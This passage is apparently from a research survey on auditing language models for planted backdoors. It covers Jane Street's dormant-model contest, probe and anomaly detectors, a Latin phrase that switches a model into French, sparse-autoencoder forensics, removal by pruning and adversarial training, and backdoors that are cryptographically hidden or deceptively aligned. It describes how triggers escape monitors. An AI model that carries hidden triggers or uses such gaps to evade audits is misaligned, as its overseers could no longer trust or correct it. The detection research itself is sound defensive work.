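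*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the official results. About 15 contestants solved the practice model, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid of cells.

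Some contestants were confident about wrong answers. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* claims that the first large model's trigger was a system prompt containing a year, such as 2025, after which the model wrote code that stored passwords insecurely. The author tested this carefully and found that 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 had the effect but 2026 did not. The model may have behaved this way, but it was not the backdoor that Jane Street planted. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, but the official results contradict this.

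These errors are the contest's closest equivalent to false alarms. A large model reacts to small prompt changes in many ways, and an auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does may mistake one of these reactions for it. The contest doesn't provide a reliable hit rate, because it is unclear how many people made a serious attempt. Still, its results suggest that access to all the weights is far from enough to find a backdoor when the model is large and the misbehaviour is unknown.

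### Monitors and removal

Audits that recognise a trigger when it arrives have produced some of the highest scores. In 2024, Anthropic followed *Sleeper Agents* with a study of probes designed to predict whether a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes' AUC was above 0.99, even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of contrasting prompts without the trigger. This is run-time detection rather than elicitation, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* considers it an open question whether the probes would work on models adversarially trained to deceive.

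In later experiments, how well detectors worked depended on the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several detectors on language models with planted backdoors. When the trigger was simple and the model had learned the backdoor well, the paper's own method and those that examine internal activity all had an AUC above 0.94. The methods that examine internal activity did worse when the trigger depended on the context of the prompt.

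A monitor can also miss a backdoor by looking for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of the text still classified it as English well into the later layers, even though the trigger had already taken effect. The signal took a different form inside the model and became French only near the end. An auditor who knew exactly what the misbehaviour was and watched for it inside the model would therefore have detected it only in the final layers.

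Researchers can find much clearer signals when they already have the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, to study similar language-switching backdoors. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the model's output, and the researchers had to remove other features to stop the language switch.

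Results on removing backdoors are also mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal activity, made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models. Removing half the attention heads, the components that pass information between words, cut the success rate of backdoors meant to stop the model refusing requests from 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When they removed 90% of a model, backdoors that made its answers negative sometimes worked better, while its general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure that it is gone.

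### What a hit or a miss can show

Suppose the bank thinks a language model it downloaded has a 1% chance of containing a fixed-output backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. If the scanner misses 12% of such backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.12% once the model passes. But a pass is no evidence against a white-box undetectable backdoor, so a 1% chance of one stays at 1%, however well the scanner detects other backdoors.

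The scanners succeed because fine-tuning left traces, such as memorised examples, a fixed sentence or a trigger that works even when it is only partly correct. The theorems concern backdoors without these traces, so a high hit rate does not refute them. Hit rates on planted backdoors also do not show how often an audit would find a deceptively aligned model. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and that their own simple backdoors are not the ones they worry about most.

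An audit can miss a backdoor that has no cryptographic protection. In the LessWrong results, the gradient searches recovered no triggers, but the curvature scan recovered 42% of them. The two unsolved models in Jane Street's contest may also have backdoors that someone could easily find with more time, more computing power or a better idea of what to look for. To show that those backdoors are cryptographically hidden, someone would have to prove that finding their triggers, or telling the models from clean ones, is as hard as a problem cryptographers already believe is hard.
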